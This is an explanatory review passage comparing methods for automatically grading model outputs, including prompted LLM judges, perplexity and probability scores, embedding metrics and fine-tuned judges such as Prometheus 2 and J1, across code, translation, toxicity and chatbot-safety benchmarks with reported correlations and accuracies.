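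The output-based row shows the best of nine methods, while the embedding and probability rows each show the best of two, so the output-based row had more chances to include a high score. This hardly matters for translation, where GPT-4o with a plain prompt reached 0.79 by itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, cites the translation result, 0.81 against 0.34 for ChrF++, as evidence that LLM judges are particularly effective for code translation. The results in the other two columns don't support extending that claim to programming tasks in general.

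### Why the result depends on the task

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to how the responses and references are written. A translated program often copies the original statement by statement, with small changes for the new language, whereas the reference does the same job differently. This lowers agreement with human raters for every method that relies on the reference. A prompted judge can compare the translation with the original program and use what it learned about both languages in training.

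The generation tasks mostly test whether a model calls a project's own functions at the right point with the right arguments. A response with the same calls as the reference is probably good, so counting the words they share works well. The judges had little understanding of those functions, and their wider knowledge didn't help.

In code summarization, many responses explained the code step by step when the task called for a short statement of its purpose. The LLM judges seldom lowered their scores for this. Word-matching metrics did, because a long explanation shares little wording with a short reference, but they also penalize good summaries that use different words from the reference.

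Two of the graded responses illustrate this. The first is a Python translation of a C program that generates pseudo-random numbers with its own formula and a fixed seed. The translation calls the standard library's generator instead and doesn't use the seed. The human score was 3.25. GPT-4o gave a 3 and correctly objected that the translation had lost the original logic, but missed an off-by-one error in the range of possible numbers. The second is a model's summary of a Java method, which runs to several paragraphs and includes identifier names, error handling and debug output. The human score was 2.75, but GPT-4o gave a 5 and called the summary "extremely clear, concise, and well-structured".

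### Do human-like score distributions help?

The researchers compared score distributions as well as correlations. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the human scores peak between 0.6 and 0.8. The scores from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2.5 and G-Eval peak in the same range and have a similar spread. ChrF++ and MoverScore scores peak much lower, so their averages are well below the human average. GPTScore's scores peak near the human scores on translation and generation but are less spread out.

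Wang and colleagues report that the methods agreeing best with human raters also have the most human-like score distributions. But a judge can have a similar distribution and still agree poorly with the raters. On translation, the scores from Prometheus 2, a fine-tuned judge, peaked in about the same place as the human scores but had a correlation with them of only 0.39. Randomly assigning the human scores to the responses would reproduce the human distribution exactly, yet the correlation would be near zero. A realistic distribution is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell good responses from bad ones.

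The scores of the embedding-based methods had a Spearman correlation with those of word-matching metrics of up to 0.81 on translation and 0.80 on generation, so replacing words with vectors apparently changed the scores little. The scores of the probability-based and output-based methods were less similar to those of the word-matching metrics.

On translation, the four methods that used large models, three of them on GPT-4o, correlated with each other at 0.83 or more. The judges built on small models never correlated with each other above 0.27 on any task. They did not agree with people either, which suggests that their scores contained a lot of noise. On summarization, two large-model methods correlated with each other at 0.79, but no large-model method correlated with people above 0.25 by the same measure. Those judges applied a fairly consistent standard that the human raters did not share.

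### Family or model?

The families in this comparison used very different models. BERTScore and MoverScore used UniXcoder, a code model from 2022, and the probability-based methods used davinci-002. The best output-based results came from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, which Wang and colleagues class as having more than 100 billion parameters. The output-based family could therefore have done better because its models were newer and larger.

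The next table includes smaller prompted models. It gives Spearman correlations with the human scores, again multiplied by 100.

| Method | Model | Translation | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | GPT-4o | 70.67 | 54.70 |
| Prompt | DeepSeek-V2.5 | 62.43 | 66.39 |
| Prompt | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 16B | 33.10 | 15.71 |
| Prompt | Mixtral 8x7B, 47B | 24.67 | 14.41 |
| Prompt | Llama 2, 13B | 2.61 | 23.91 |
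| FFLM | davinci-002 | 34.03 | 29.31 |
| GPTScore | davinci-002 | 33.53 | 46.65 |
| MoverScore | UniXcoder | 28.29 | 46.64 |

Prompted models range from 0.03 to 0.71 on translation, a wider spread than the gap between the best methods of any two families. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite did much worse than the probability-based methods on generation and no better on translation, though the translation result depends on the measure, since its Pearson correlation was higher than theirs (0.46 against 0.35). A small prompted judge therefore has no clear advantage over the older families here. The two fine-tuned judges also scored far below GPT-4o.

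The human raters, the embedding-based methods and GPTScore received the reference answer, while the prompted judges received only the instruction, the response and the aspects to grade. This probably put the judges at a disadvantage on translation and generation, where their lead might have been larger with a reference.

The missing reference could also explain the poor results on summarization. A rater who sees a one-line reference knows that the task calls for one line. The judges had no such example and may have favored thorough summaries as a result. Wang and colleagues attribute the high scores for long summaries to verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, but their design cannot separate this bias from the effect of the missing reference.

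### The same model, prompted or measured by probability

Separating the effect of the method from that of the model requires running two methods on the same model. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) did this to test what models know about language. The models' written judgments did worse than measurements taken directly from their probabilities, and the results became less consistent as the question moved further from predicting the next word. The study tested linguistic knowledge, so its findings may not apply to judges, which have to assess quality.

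*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of grading responses without a reference answer. The researchers prompted each model for a score and, separately, measured the perplexity of the response given the task. They used eight datasets covering news summaries, review summaries, conversations, stories, reasoning problems and general questions. Human raters had scored 34 qualities in all, such as fluency, surprise and logical correctness.

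Perplexity restates the average log probability from the GPTScore formula:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability)

A response with an average log probability of −1.50 has a perplexity of about 4.5. Predictable responses have low perplexity, so the method treats a low value as a sign of quality.

The researchers wrote three prompts for the prompted scores and averaged 20 replies for each score. The shortest prompt only asked for a grade of the quality, while the most detailed included a full rubric. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with human scores for these two prompts.

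| Model | Perplexity | Bare prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.311 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.333 | – | 0.266 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.469 |

Across the four general open models, perplexity averages 0.30, the bare prompt 0.29 and the full rubric 0.34. With the model held fixed, the two families differ by only a few hundredths, compared with 0.47 on code translation. Here, moving from an open model to GPT-4 Turbo mattered more than the choice of family, although the researchers had no perplexity scores for GPT-4 Turbo to compare with its prompted scores.

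Perplexity did best on the quality of the writing. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.43 for fluency and 0.73 for readability, compared with 0.31 and 0.34 for the best prompt. This is plausible because clumsy or ungrammatical text is also improbable. Perplexity did poorly where a fluent answer could still be wrong or beside the point. On reasoning problems, it reached 0.16, compared with 0.39 for the full rubric. On a test of whether a reply in a conversation was grounded in the material provided, perplexity from Llama 3 8B reached 0.01, compared with 0.23 for the best prompt with the same model.

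Perplexity's correlation of exactly 1.000 with human ratings of harmlessness is its least credible result. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the training that stops models from producing harmful text. It more likely means that very few responses had a harmlessness rating. Any two points lie on a straight line, but many ratings on a coarse scale would be unlikely to line up exactly with perplexities. Across the seven content-based criteria, which include harmlessness, perplexity averages 0.55 and the best single prompt 0.49. Without harmlessness, the averages are 0.47 and 0.45, so most of perplexity's advantage disappears.

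The study also tested a weak form of the probability-based approach. It used a single perplexity per response for every quality, from fluency to surprise. GPTScore changes the request for each quality, which might have helped. One response with an enormous perplexity can also distort Pearson's correlation. The average log probability would put the responses in exactly the reverse order, but its values would be less extreme. However, perplexity took much less computation, because it needed a single pass while each prompted score came from 20 replies.

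A written score can agree less well with human raters than a probability does, because it requires more of the model. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), a study of relevance judgments for search results, points out that a model writing a label must follow the instruction, use the scale consistently and format its answer correctly, as well as judge relevance. Small models struggle with these extra steps. Perplexity beat every prompt for only two of the models that Murugadoss and colleagues tested, Mistral and Prometheus 2.

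However, text can have low perplexity without being well written, for example if it keeps repeating a common phrase. For models that generate text without a prompt, *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) recommends new evaluations that combine large LLM judges with checks on diversity. Nine people compared 35-word extracts from twelve text generators and from real text. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the ranking from Nemotron-3-Ultra, a judge with 550 billion parameters. With only about a dozen systems to rank, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Another prompted judge, MiniMax-M3, declared many ties and showed almost no correlation with people, so prompting an LLM does not by itself guarantee agreement with human raters either.

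*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on questions with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. It compared the average of 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses with perplexities from 56 models, scores from six reward models and grades from four LLM judges. All three kinds of method agreed less with people when the responses were of similar quality, and also when the raters disagreed with one another. The first drop is partly a statistical effect, because leaving out responses with unusually high or low ratings narrows the range of human scores, which lowers the correlation even if the judge's errors stay the same size. The second drop is harder to dismiss as a statistical effect, and it occurs with perplexity as well as prompting, though perhaps not to the same degree.

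### Other comparisons on code

A second study of programming tasks produced a different ranking. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) compares word-matching metrics, embedding-based methods and prompted judges on four datasets that developers had rated. CoNaLa contains short Python solutions to questions from Stack Overflow, and Card2Code contains code for cards in a computer game. The other two contain bug fixes and summaries of Java code. All the prompted judges ran on GPT-4o mini. One received a single sentence asking for a correctness score, and another, ICE-Score, also received evaluation criteria. The table gives Kendall's tau with the human scores.

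| Dataset | Best word-matching metric | Best embedding-based method | One-sentence prompt | ICE-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa | 0.474 | 0.437 | 0.424 | 0.593 |
| Card2Code | 0.688 | 0.651 | 0.664 | 0.588 |
| Bug fixes | 0.396 | 0.186 | 0.347 | 0.421 |
| Java summaries | 0.192 | 0.235 | 0.310 | 0.302 |

The one-sentence prompt agreed with human raters less than a word-matching metric did on all three code datasets, but it won on the summaries, the task on which Wang and colleagues had found that LLM judges performed worst. ICE-Score beat the older methods on CoNaLa and the bug fixes but came last on Card2Code. So the same small model could rank above or below the other families, depending on the dataset and the wording of the prompt.

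The figures for summaries are low throughout, partly because the developers who rated them often disagreed, with an average kappa of only 0.16 between pairs on that dataset. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, rejected what appears to be the same set of ratings for this reason and collected their own. Nine people with experience in Java and Python rated 1,163 summaries for content, conciseness and ease of understanding, with three raters per summary. They agreed much more, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.56 and 0.81.

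On these summaries, GPT-4 Turbo reached moderate agreement with the human ratings. The raters had detailed guidelines. They rated the original developers' comments along with the other summaries, so nobody treated those comments as reference answers. This removes one of the differences between people and judges in the study by Wang and colleagues. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review, also lists a study in which LLM judges' scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.59 and 0.84. The poor results that Wang and colleagues found for summaries therefore look specific to their dataset and setup.

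Crupi and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by giving eight models the same prompts. Three DeepSeek Coder models, with up to 33 billion parameters, gave no usable judgment for more than half of the summaries, so the researchers dropped them from that task. The models also judged whether functions were correct, with test results as the standard, and the smallest ones did no better than chance. GPT-4 Turbo was the best overall, but its kappa was only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python, and it judged half of the faulty Java functions to be correct. Its agreement with human raters on summaries therefore doesn't show how well it can spot faulty code.

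None of these code studies used a judge newer than the GPT-4o generation. Current models are far better at programming, so the absolute figures probably understate what a judge can do today. A newer model would presumably improve probability-based methods too, if its developer gives access to the probabilities.

### Dedicated classifiers and metrics

For some tasks, developers have built specialized tools that can be used instead of an LLM judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared the two for toxicity. Fifteen people rated each of 521 sentences from 1 to 7, and ten current models rated the same sentences with a variety of prompts and scales. The researchers also ran two widely used classifiers, Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, and Detoxify, which is open and builds on BERT.

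Bias here is the difference between a method's average score and the human average. The LLM judges' bias averaged 0.16 points in absolute value, compared with 0.82 for Perspective and 1.03 for Detoxify. Both classifiers rated the sentences as less toxic than people did. With a minimal prompt that had no examples, the judges' average bias was still only 0.21, so their advantage did not come from examples in the prompts.

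Part of this gap may come from the conversion to a common scale. Perspective returns a probability p that a text is toxic, which becomes 1 + 6p when mapped evenly onto the human scale. A mildly rude sentence that few readers would call toxic might get a probability of 0.1, which becomes 1.6, but people rating how toxic it is could reasonably give it a 3. The classifier would then look biased even if its probability were accurate. This kind of bias can often be removed with a small set of human ratings, and it matters less to a moderator who only wants to see the worst comments first.

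The choice of sentences may also have favoured the LLM judges, because another language model, Grok 4.1, wrote the sentences, while Detoxify was trained on online comments. The researchers left out the most toxic sentences to protect the raters, so the comparison excludes the material that moderators most need to catch. The comparison supports using an LLM judge to measure degrees of toxicity on a human scale, but it does not show which tool is better at finding severe abuse.

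On sentiment, by contrast, two simple tools that use word lists and rules had slightly smaller biases (0.05 points for VADER and 0.02 for TextBlob) than the judges, whose average was 0.07. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so a tool that rates one sentence two points too high and the next two points too low has no bias. On individual sentences, the judges were more accurate than the word-list tools, with an average error of 0.37 points.

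In translation between human languages, a dedicated metric compared more favorably with a recent model. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English–Russian translations. They used two linguists' annotations as the standard and the third's as a human baseline. The automatic methods were xCOMET-XXL, a metric previously trained on human error annotations, and GPT-5.4 with several prompts.

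When picking the better of two translations, xCOMET-XXL agreed with the linguists in 58.3% of cases, and GPT-5.4 agreed with them in 53.7% to 60.0% across five fairly standard prompts. GPT-5.4 was better at finding individual errors. It scored 0.31 to 0.36 on F1, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of marked errors that were real, while xCOMET-XXL scored 0.24.

A prompt that Popov and colleagues developed raised GPT-5.4's scores to 67.0% for choosing the better translation and 0.49 for finding errors. The third linguist scored 75.3% and 0.46. GPT-5.4's gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had compared versions of their prompt on the same 600 translations. Even with that advantage, GPT-5.4 was less reliable than a professional at choosing the better translation, although it found errors about as well.

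## Do models trained to judge do better than large general models that are only prompted?

The toxicity classifiers and the translation metric described above each do one job. Fine-tuned judges are more flexible because they still read a prompt and write a verdict. Most developers start with a small open model and train it on thousands of example judgments. Such a judge costs less to run than a large commercial model, keeps private data in-house, and stays the same until its owner changes it.

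### How developers make a fine-tuned judge

*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge that comes in two sizes, built in four steps from the open models Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

1. Collect judgments. Kim's group started from a dataset that GPT-4 had produced for the first Prometheus model. It has 1,000 rubrics and 20,000 instructions. Each instruction comes with a reference answer and five responses, one for each score from 1 to 5, and each response has written feedback.
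2. Turn the scores into comparisons. Five responses make ten pairs, so the 20,000 instructions yield 200,000 pairs. The response with the higher score counts as the better one, and GPT-4 wrote a comparison of the two.
3. Train two copies of the model, one on the 100,000 scored responses and one on the pairs. The copy sees the instruction, the response or pair, the reference answer and the rubric. Training makes it more likely to write the feedback in the dataset, followed by the verdict.
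4. Merge the two copies by averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.2 in one copy and 0.6 in the other, an equal average makes it 0.4. The version that Kim's group preferred also discards some of the changes made in training, at random, and scales up the rest.

Merging two copies of a model, each trained on one task, worked better than training one copy on both. With Mixtral, the merged model's scores had an average correlation of 0.670 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.625 for a copy trained on scores alone and 0.595 for a copy trained on both tasks. Merging two copies trained on the same kind of data didn't help, so the benefit apparently comes from combining the two tasks, though Kim and colleagues don't claim to know why merging helps.

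Five people with a background in language processing checked 200 of the written comparisons and found that 99.5% were consistent with the verdict. They did not check whether the winning response was really better, so that judgment comes from GPT-4 alone.

To grade a response with Prometheus 2, the user supplies the instruction, the response, a reference answer and a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5. The model writes feedback, then the score. For a comparison, the user supplies two responses and a criterion, and the model picks A or B. It has no format for ties, ten-point scales or checklists, which a large general model can handle if the prompt explains them.

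The next table shows the results of the training. The FLASK column gives the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and human scores for a set of responses rated on various skills. The other columns give the share of response pairs, excluding ties, for which the judge and the human raters preferred the same response.

| Judge | FLASK | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | Auto-J Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
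| Mistral 7B | 0.377 | 67.4% | 63.8% | 60.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 74.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.420 | 77.4% | 71.4% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 85.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.679 | 91.0% | 79.9% | 83.1% |

Training helped in every column, although Mixtral gained only half a point on MT-Bench. GPT-4 still agreed with people better than either version of Prometheus 2. The larger Prometheus 2 did better than GPT-4 on a test set that the developers made in the same way as the training data, with scores from an earlier version of GPT-4. Its correlation with those scores was 0.898, compared with 0.753 for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. This shows that Prometheus 2 learned to reproduce the older model's scores, but it is little evidence of agreement with people.

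### Judges outside their own test sets

Developers usually report a new judge's results on their own test set. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested each of four early judges on the others' test sets. PandaLM was trained on GPT-3.5's choices between two responses, JudgeLM on GPT-4's grades for pairs of responses, and the first Prometheus on GPT-4's scores for single responses. The fourth, Auto-J, can score or compare responses, and the paper lists people as the source of its training labels.

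The table's first three columns give the percentage of pairs on which the judge matched the test labels, and the last gives a Pearson correlation. Prometheus can't compare two responses directly, so the researchers had it score each one and counted the higher-scoring one as its choice.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
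| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

Prometheus is the most extreme case. It easily beat GPT-4 on Prometheus's own test but scored 30 points lower than GPT-4 on the JudgeLM and PandaLM tests. When the researchers asked it to choose between two responses, it matched only 25% of the labels on JudgeLM's test. Auto-J, which was trained both to score single responses and to compare pairs, did much better, even beating PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

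None of the four judges had trained on conversations with more than one turn. On MT-Bench's two-turn questions, they matched between 49% and 55% of the labels, compared with 67% for GPT-4. They did even worse on the four adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the more polished answer is the wrong one. All four judges scored below 50% on each part, which is worse than chance. On one part they scored between 17% and 23%, while GPT-4 scored 64%. The judges had evidently learned to reward polish because it is a good guide to quality in ordinary data.

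Huang and colleagues then checked whether the judges still followed instructions. They rewrote the prompts to ask about a single quality, such as whether an answer was factually correct. This made almost no difference to Auto-J's score on detecting invented facts in question answering, which was 58.3% with the rewritten prompt and 59.6% with its usual one. When told to explain their reasoning before the verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM both kept to the format they were trained on. The one clear exception was a set of safety comparisons, where the rewritten prompt raised Auto-J's score from 72% to 87%, so it could still follow some instructions.

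The researchers concluded that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task. To support this, they trained three new models on each judge's data. One generated its verdict as text, like the original judges. Another had a simple classifier in place of its output layer. The third was DeBERTa, a model about twenty times smaller that doesn't generate text. On JudgeLM's test the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. The results on the PandaLM and Prometheus data were similarly close, but DeBERTa fell well behind on Auto-J's data, possibly because many of those texts were too long for it.

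So a model doesn't need the abilities of a large language model to do well on these test sets. That does not prove that the original judges work like classifiers inside, because any models that fit the same labels well will tend to agree. The fact that the judges ignored instructions is stronger evidence that they do. But the study covers models from 2023 with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and some of their failures may be due to their size.

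Even narrow trained judges can save money when combined with a larger model. Huang and colleagues estimated a judge's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, and sent the least confident half of the cases to GPT-4. Averaged over four test sets, JudgeLM and GPT-4 together scored 77.5%, compared with 69.7% for JudgeLM alone and 78.9% for GPT-4 alone, with half the API fees of sending every case to GPT-4.

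### Trained judges on code and safety

Wang and colleagues compared methods on code, including two trained judges and the models those judges were trained from. The table gives Pearson correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Translation | Generation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.03 | 22.89 | −15.81 |
| Auto-J, trained from Llama 2 13B | 14.43 | 38.92 | −4.92 |
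| Mixtral 8x7B | 34.07 | 25.32 | −8.98 |
| Prometheus 2, trained from Mixtral 8x7B | 39.25 | 40.33 | −17.14 |
| GPT-4o | 79.11 | 57.02 | 23.15 |

On translation and generation, training raised the correlation with human ratings by 5 to 16 points. With 150 responses per task, the 5-point gain could easily be chance, but all four changes were increases. Both trained judges were still far behind GPT-4o, especially on translation. On summarization, Prometheus 2 did worse than the untrained Mixtral, and neither trained judge agreed with people at all.

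Wang's group suggests that the trained judges are too small and that their training data contain few hard programming tasks. Prometheus 2 was also trained with a reference answer in every prompt, but Wang's group tested it without one. When Kim's group removed the reference on FLASK, the larger Prometheus 2 fell from 0.555 to 0.411, while GPT-4 fell from 0.679 to 0.616. The missing reference may therefore explain part of the gap on code, but it can hardly explain the 40-point gap on translation.

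Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, compared 37 general models and five specialized ones on 534 items. The task for most items was to judge whether a chatbot's reply was harmful, for example by helping with a crime, revealing personal information or damaging a brand. The rest covered truthfulness and whether two statements meant the same thing. One person labelled every item, so a high score may partly reflect that person's reading of the criteria.

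All five specialized models did worse on average than the baseline, Qwen2.5 7B, a small general model with a basic prompt. Only one of the five, the 7B version of Prometheus 2, is a trained judge, and it did better than the baseline on personal information but worse in every other category. The other four are safety filters, which companies use to block harmful content. IBM's Granite 3 Guardian beat the baseline in four of the six categories of harmful content, but the two versions of Google's ShieldGemma did no better than guessing. GPT-4o was the best general model, with an F1 of 0.96.

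These results are a reason to be careful about giving a specialized model a new task, but they are weaker evidence about the value of training. Prometheus 2 had to give yes-or-no verdicts, which it had not been trained to do, and it may again have lacked reference answers. The baseline was also unusually good for a small model. In an earlier round, Biskupski and Kleber had dropped every other general model with up to 8 billion parameters, including Mistral 7B, for poor accuracy. They did not report how Prometheus 2 compared with the model it was built on, so the study does not show whether the training helped or hurt.

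### Adapting a judge with 32 vectors

The case for training looks stronger when the judge learns one well-defined task from human ratings. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) used conversations between customers and an online shop's chatbot. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The researchers trained on 9,615 rated replies and tested on another 1,941.

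They left the judge itself unchanged and used a technique called soft prompt tuning. The technique puts a few extra vectors in front of those for the prompt's own tokens. The extra vectors don't correspond to any words, and training is free to set them to whatever values work best:

1. Place 32 vectors in front of the prompt, which contains a short rubric, the customer's message and the chatbot's reply. For bias and personalization, add the customer's profile.
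2. Run the model and look at the probability it gives to the correct score, which is the average human rating rounded to a whole number.
3. Adjust the 32 vectors to raise that probability, and leave all the model's own weights alone.
4. Repeat for all the examples, three times over, with a separate set of vectors for each quality.

If each vector has 4,096 entries, the adaptation has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 9 billion in the model. One copy of the model can serve several grading tasks by switching vectors.

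With trained vectors, the open model Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people better than two hosted judges, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three qualities. All four open models in the study also agreed with people better with the vectors than with the short rubric alone, on every quality. Random, untrained vectors, used as a control, sometimes helped when the untuned judge was very poor, but trained vectors did better in nearly every case.

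Some of the gains are large because agreement with the human raters was very poor to begin with. On the toxicity scale, 5 means polite and 1 means very toxic. With the short rubric, Llama 3.1 8B had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.54, worse than chance. Reversing its scores would have raised this to 0.39, so the model was partly using the scale backwards. Qwen 3.5 9B started at −0.40, and giving it the longer guideline that the human raters had used raised this to 0.76 without any training. The trained vectors did better, but the guideline accounts for most of the improvement.

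The hosted GPT judges never received the longer guideline, which might have improved their results too. The comparison therefore shows only that a small judge trained on 9,615 examples can beat larger ones prompted with a short rubric. Janusko and colleagues also trained each judge from two starting points, random vectors and vectors copied from a sentence such as "Rate the toxicity", and reported the better test-set result. This selection probably matters little for Qwen 3.5 9B, because repeated training runs gave almost the same results.

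Alpha also penalizes a judge that is consistently too harsh or too generous. A judge that learned only where these raters place their 3s and 4s would therefore raise its alpha a lot without getting better at telling good replies from bad ones. Janusko's group thinks much of the improvement is this kind of calibration. It is still useful to a company that wants scores on its own scale.

The researchers also tested the toxicity vectors on ToxiGen, a set of short texts about social groups, to see whether they worked beyond the dataset they were trained on. They used 940 texts with human ratings and flipped the scale to match. Without vectors, three of the four open models had a negative alpha. With them, Qwen 3.5 9B reached 0.62 and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.41. The vectors therefore still worked on texts unrelated to online shopping, though with clearly lower agreement. The researchers did not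 run this test on the hosted judges, and they ran no comparable test for bias or personalization.

Even fewer ratings can be enough to train a usable judge. For *ALMA*, a project at Meta, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) had people rate 4,000 responses from 0 to 10, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the ratings. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known better answer, the model's accuracy was 49% when prompted with three examples and 67% after fine-tuning. Using probability-weighted scores instead of whole numbers raised it to 85%. Many of the earlier errors were presumably ties, which are common with whole-number scores. A final round of training on 20,000 of the judge's own scores raised accuracy to 86%.

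The starting model was again weak, because this version of Llama 3 had not been trained to follow instructions. The trained judge also got only 54% right on RewardBench's difficult chat questions. Still, a small team could obtain 4,000 ratings.

### Judges trained to reason

All these judges learn to copy a given verdict. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used reinforcement learning instead, in which the model generates its own reasoning and receives a reward when its verdict is right. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this the dominant way to train judges that compare two responses.

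In *J1*, for example, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, built 22,000 pairs of responses in which they knew the better one without asking anybody. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was one with a wrong final answer. For 17,000 requests from real chatbot users, they had a model alter each request slightly and answer the altered version, so the worse response may be well written but answers the wrong question.

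During training, the judge writes several lines of reasoning about the same pair of responses, each ending in a verdict. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so if six of eight verdicts are correct, the average reward is 0.75. Training then makes the six correct attempts more likely, because their reward is above the average, and the two wrong ones less likely. To discourage position bias, the judge is also given each pair in both orders and can earn a reward only for getting both right. The judge is prompted to reason before deciding, but the rewards depend only on its verdicts. In its reasoning, the trained judge lists criteria, writes its own reference answer and checks the responses against it.

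The table gives accuracy in percent. The human votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The correctness column covers questions with checkable answers. JudgeBench contains hard pairs of answers, and a verdict counts only if it is right with the answers shown in both orders.

| Judge | Human votes | Correctness | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.4 | 54.7 | 69.5 | 32.3 |
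| J1 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 48.6 |
| J1 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, only prompted | 68.0 | 76.5 | 90.6 | 68.9 |

The larger J1 became much better at identifying correct answers, but it gained only 0.4 points at predicting human votes, which is about the size of the sampling error. GPT-4o, by contrast, scored higher on human votes (67.1%) than on correctness (57.6%). Training on pairs with a definite right answer makes a judge better at finding right answers, but users' preferences depend partly on other things.

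DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model, beat J1 in three of these four columns without any training as a judge. Whitehouse's group also tested a version of Llama 70B trained for general reasoning on R1's examples. It scored 66.1% on human votes and 71.1% on correctness, nearly as good as J1. But it scored only 46.0% on JudgeBench, so training for judging did help on hard pairs.

The models J1 was compared with date from 2024 and early 2025, so its results don't show how such a judge would compare with the strongest models of late 2026. Those models have all had extensive training in reasoning, which probably makes them harder to beat.

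Newer work tries to learn more from each training example. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* points out that a reward for the final verdict treats every reasoning step alike and ignores any explanation that came with the label. Its method uses those explanations. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains one compact model to imitate the discussion among a panel of judges, which avoids running several large models. It also repeats the criticism that judges trained on finished verdicts tend to memorize patterns.

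### Size, task or labels?

Trained judges that do worse than large general models usually differ from them in several ways at once. They are smaller, they often judge tasks unlike those in their training data, and many were trained on another model's judgments. The effects of these differences are worth trying to separate because each calls for a different remedy.

Model size clearly matters, but it doesn't explain every result. On human votes, Llama 3.3 70B, which wasn't trained to judge, beat the trained J1 8B by almost 6 points, a larger gap than training produced at either size. The trained 8B judge matched the same 70B model on RewardBench, so training can make up for size on some tasks. Prometheus 2 7B lost to a general model with the same number of parameters, and Qwen 3.5 9B with its 32 vectors beat hosted judges that are presumably larger.

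The cross-tests by Huang's group are the best evidence for a mismatch between training and use, because they changed the task and kept the judge the same. Differences in difficulty alone can't explain why Prometheus went from well above GPT-4 to 30 points below it. The drop on ToxiGen is a milder case of the same problem. A team that can collect ratings for its own task can avoid most of this problem, as Janusko's group did.

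The effect of using GPT-4's labels is harder to assess. If Prometheus 2 had learned only GPT-4's own preferences, its agreement with GPT-4 should have risen much more than its agreement with other raters. GPT-4, people and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus all scored the same FLASK responses, and Claude had no part in the training data. Training raised the 7B model's correlation with GPT-4 by 0.17, with people by 0.17 and with Claude by 0.12. For the larger version, the gains were 0.18, 0.14 and 0.13. Prometheus 2 therefore learned a good deal from GPT-4's labels that matches human judgment, though it may also have learned a few preferences that people don't share.

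Training on human labels does not guarantee a robust judge. Auto-J, which Huang's group classes as trained on human labels, was misled by polished wrong answers about as often as the judges trained on labels from GPT models. Human ratings worked very well as training data in the study by Janusko's group, but they came from the same task and guideline as the test, and that match may explain the result more than the fact that people wrote them. Testing this would require training the same model twice on the same responses, once with human scores and once with GPT-4's, which none of these studies did.

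## What do multi-step and multi-judge frameworks add to a single prompt?

Multi-step and multi-judge frameworks use more computation on each verdict instead of training the judge. Some have a model plan the evaluation, score a response repeatedly, or review or debate its own answer. Others pool the scores of several models.

### How the main designs work

G-Eval, introduced in 2023, has the model plan the evaluation before it scores anything:

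1. Give the model the task and the grading criteria, and ask it to write a list of evaluation steps.
2. Put these steps into the grading prompt, together with the instruction and the response.
3. Run the prompt many times and collect the scores. Wang and colleagues collected 20 at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the replies vary.
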